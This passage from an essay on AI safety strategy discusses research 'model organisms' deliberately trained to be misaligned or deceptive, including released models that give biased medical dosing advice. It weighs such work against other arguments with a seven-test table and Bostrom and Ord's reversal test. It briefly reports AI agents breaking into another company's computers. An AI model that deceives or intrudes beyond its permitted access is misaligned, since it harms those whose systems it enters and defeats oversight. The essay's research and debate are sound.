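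Training can also damage the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models and found that they scored 86% as well as the original model on a test of chat quality. A different training technique largely repaired the damage. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism misbehaves, keeps its general abilities and still writes naturally. When one of the field's premises turned out to be doubtful, researchers in the field published the problem and began changing their methods.

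The 2023 proposal's safety argument also needs revisiting. It argued that model organisms were not capable enough to do serious harm and that the danger was small as long as nobody released them. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers, so it would be unwise to make a frontier model deceptive without very strong containment. The 2026 studies used models with only one or two billion parameters, far below the frontier, but both teams published their models. Most of the planted behaviors are trivial, but Wang and colleagues also released models trained to give biased medical answers, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. These models are useful for research, but nobody can recall them if someone uses them for something else.

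The table applies the seven tests to the overhang argument for building faster, to publishing human feedback research, and to small model organisms.

| Test | Overhang argument for speed | Publishing human feedback research | Training small misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument before decision? | Doubtful. OpenAI was already building AGI when it made the argument. | Yes. Christiano wrote about the idea in 2015, before joining OpenAI. | Mostly. The case appeared in 2023, when the work was just starting. |
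| Conclusion moved with the premises? | No. Altman sought far more chips a year later. | Partly. Christiano admitted a mistake but kept his conclusion. | Yes. Researchers are changing how they build the models. |
| Agreement whatever the order? | Mixed. Some people who fear AI takeover worry about overhangs, and others call the argument an excuse. | Unclear. Christiano and Habryka disagreed sharply. | Fairly good. Researchers outside the companies use the method too. |
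| Best action for safety? | No. Raising a cap in steps would avoid most of the jump. | Unclear. Waiting might have cost little. | Probably, for testing whether a method catches deception. |
| Observation that would change the plan? | Rarely stated | None stated in advance, as far as the public record shows | Yes. The proposal says what failure to produce lasting deception would mean. |
| Acceptable to a neutral judge? | Only the weak form, that a pause gains less time than it lasts | Reasonable judges could differ. | Probably, with better checks on realism |
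| Can it be undone? | No. Developers can't unlearn how to build stronger models. | No. Nobody can withdraw a published method. | Yes, if the model stays private |

The argument for building model organisms does best on these tests because the work can start with weak models and produces results within months. The same argument would do much worse if a company used it to defend making its most capable model deceptive. The overhang argument does badly as a reason to move faster, but a government designing a pause could still learn from it.

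### Rejecting arguments that are right

Someone who applies these tests too harshly will also reject good ideas. People already tend to favor whatever they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had, though about half should have preferred the other gift. A survey of electricity customers in California found a similar pattern, which is harder to explain by fondness for what they had, as may happen with a mug. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those who had the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and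 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias, and is not specifically about reversal arguments. The test is to ask someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she has to explain why the present amount is about right. Their main example is human intelligence. People who oppose a safe way of raising it rarely want to lower it either, but there are many possible levels of intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if the present one were the best.

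Competition, chip supply and investor mood set the current pace of AI progress, so it would be a similar coincidence if that pace were also the safest. Anyone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down should therefore explain why the current pace is right. The test also applies to critics. Someone who objects to training more misaligned models for research should say whether the world would be safer with fewer of them than it has now.

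An argument can meet the test by showing that the harm from changing course would outweigh the benefits of the new course, or that the change might carry a small risk of a very large loss. For example, a developer could say that a sudden halt would disrupt hospitals that rely on AI, even if a slower pace would have been better from the start.

Bostrom and Ord address the cost of change with a second thought experiment. A chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a permanent treatment that restores their intelligence. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become smarter than they were before it arrived. Almost nobody would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. That means the higher level of intelligence must be better, and people who refused the treatment when the water was clean were probably just attached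 to the level they knew.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of answering it. One limit in AI is that the status quo keeps changing. A person who wants to keep progress at its current rate is accepting enormous change, so it is unclear which option status quo bias would favor. The test also works better for quantities that can be adjusted slightly than for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

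How sure a listener should be before accepting a reversal argument depends on what each mistake would cost. If acting on a false argument does harm H, and acting on a true one brings a benefit B, she should act only if the probability that the argument is true is above

H / (H + B).

If the harm from acting on a bad argument would be nine times as large as the benefit from acting on a sound one, a decision-maker needs to be more than 90% sure the argument is sound. If the benefit would be ten times as large as the harm, about 9% is enough. Irreversible actions usually risk great harm, because nobody can limit the damage after discovering the mistake. A small trial that can be stopped may risk very little harm, and demanding near certainty would rule out most experiments.

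Refusing also does less harm when others can act instead. If an act is good and each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of recognizing this, the chance that none of them acts is 1 in 100,000, so any one of them can reasonably be cautious. But if an employee is the only person to have noticed a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, and she wrongly talks herself out of reporting it, nobody else will report it.

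Waiting can also be harmful. In a forest full of dry undergrowth, each year without a controlled burn adds fuel for the next wildfire. A forester who is only 70% sure that burning is right may do more damage by studying the question for another ten years than by burning a small area in the next damp spell.
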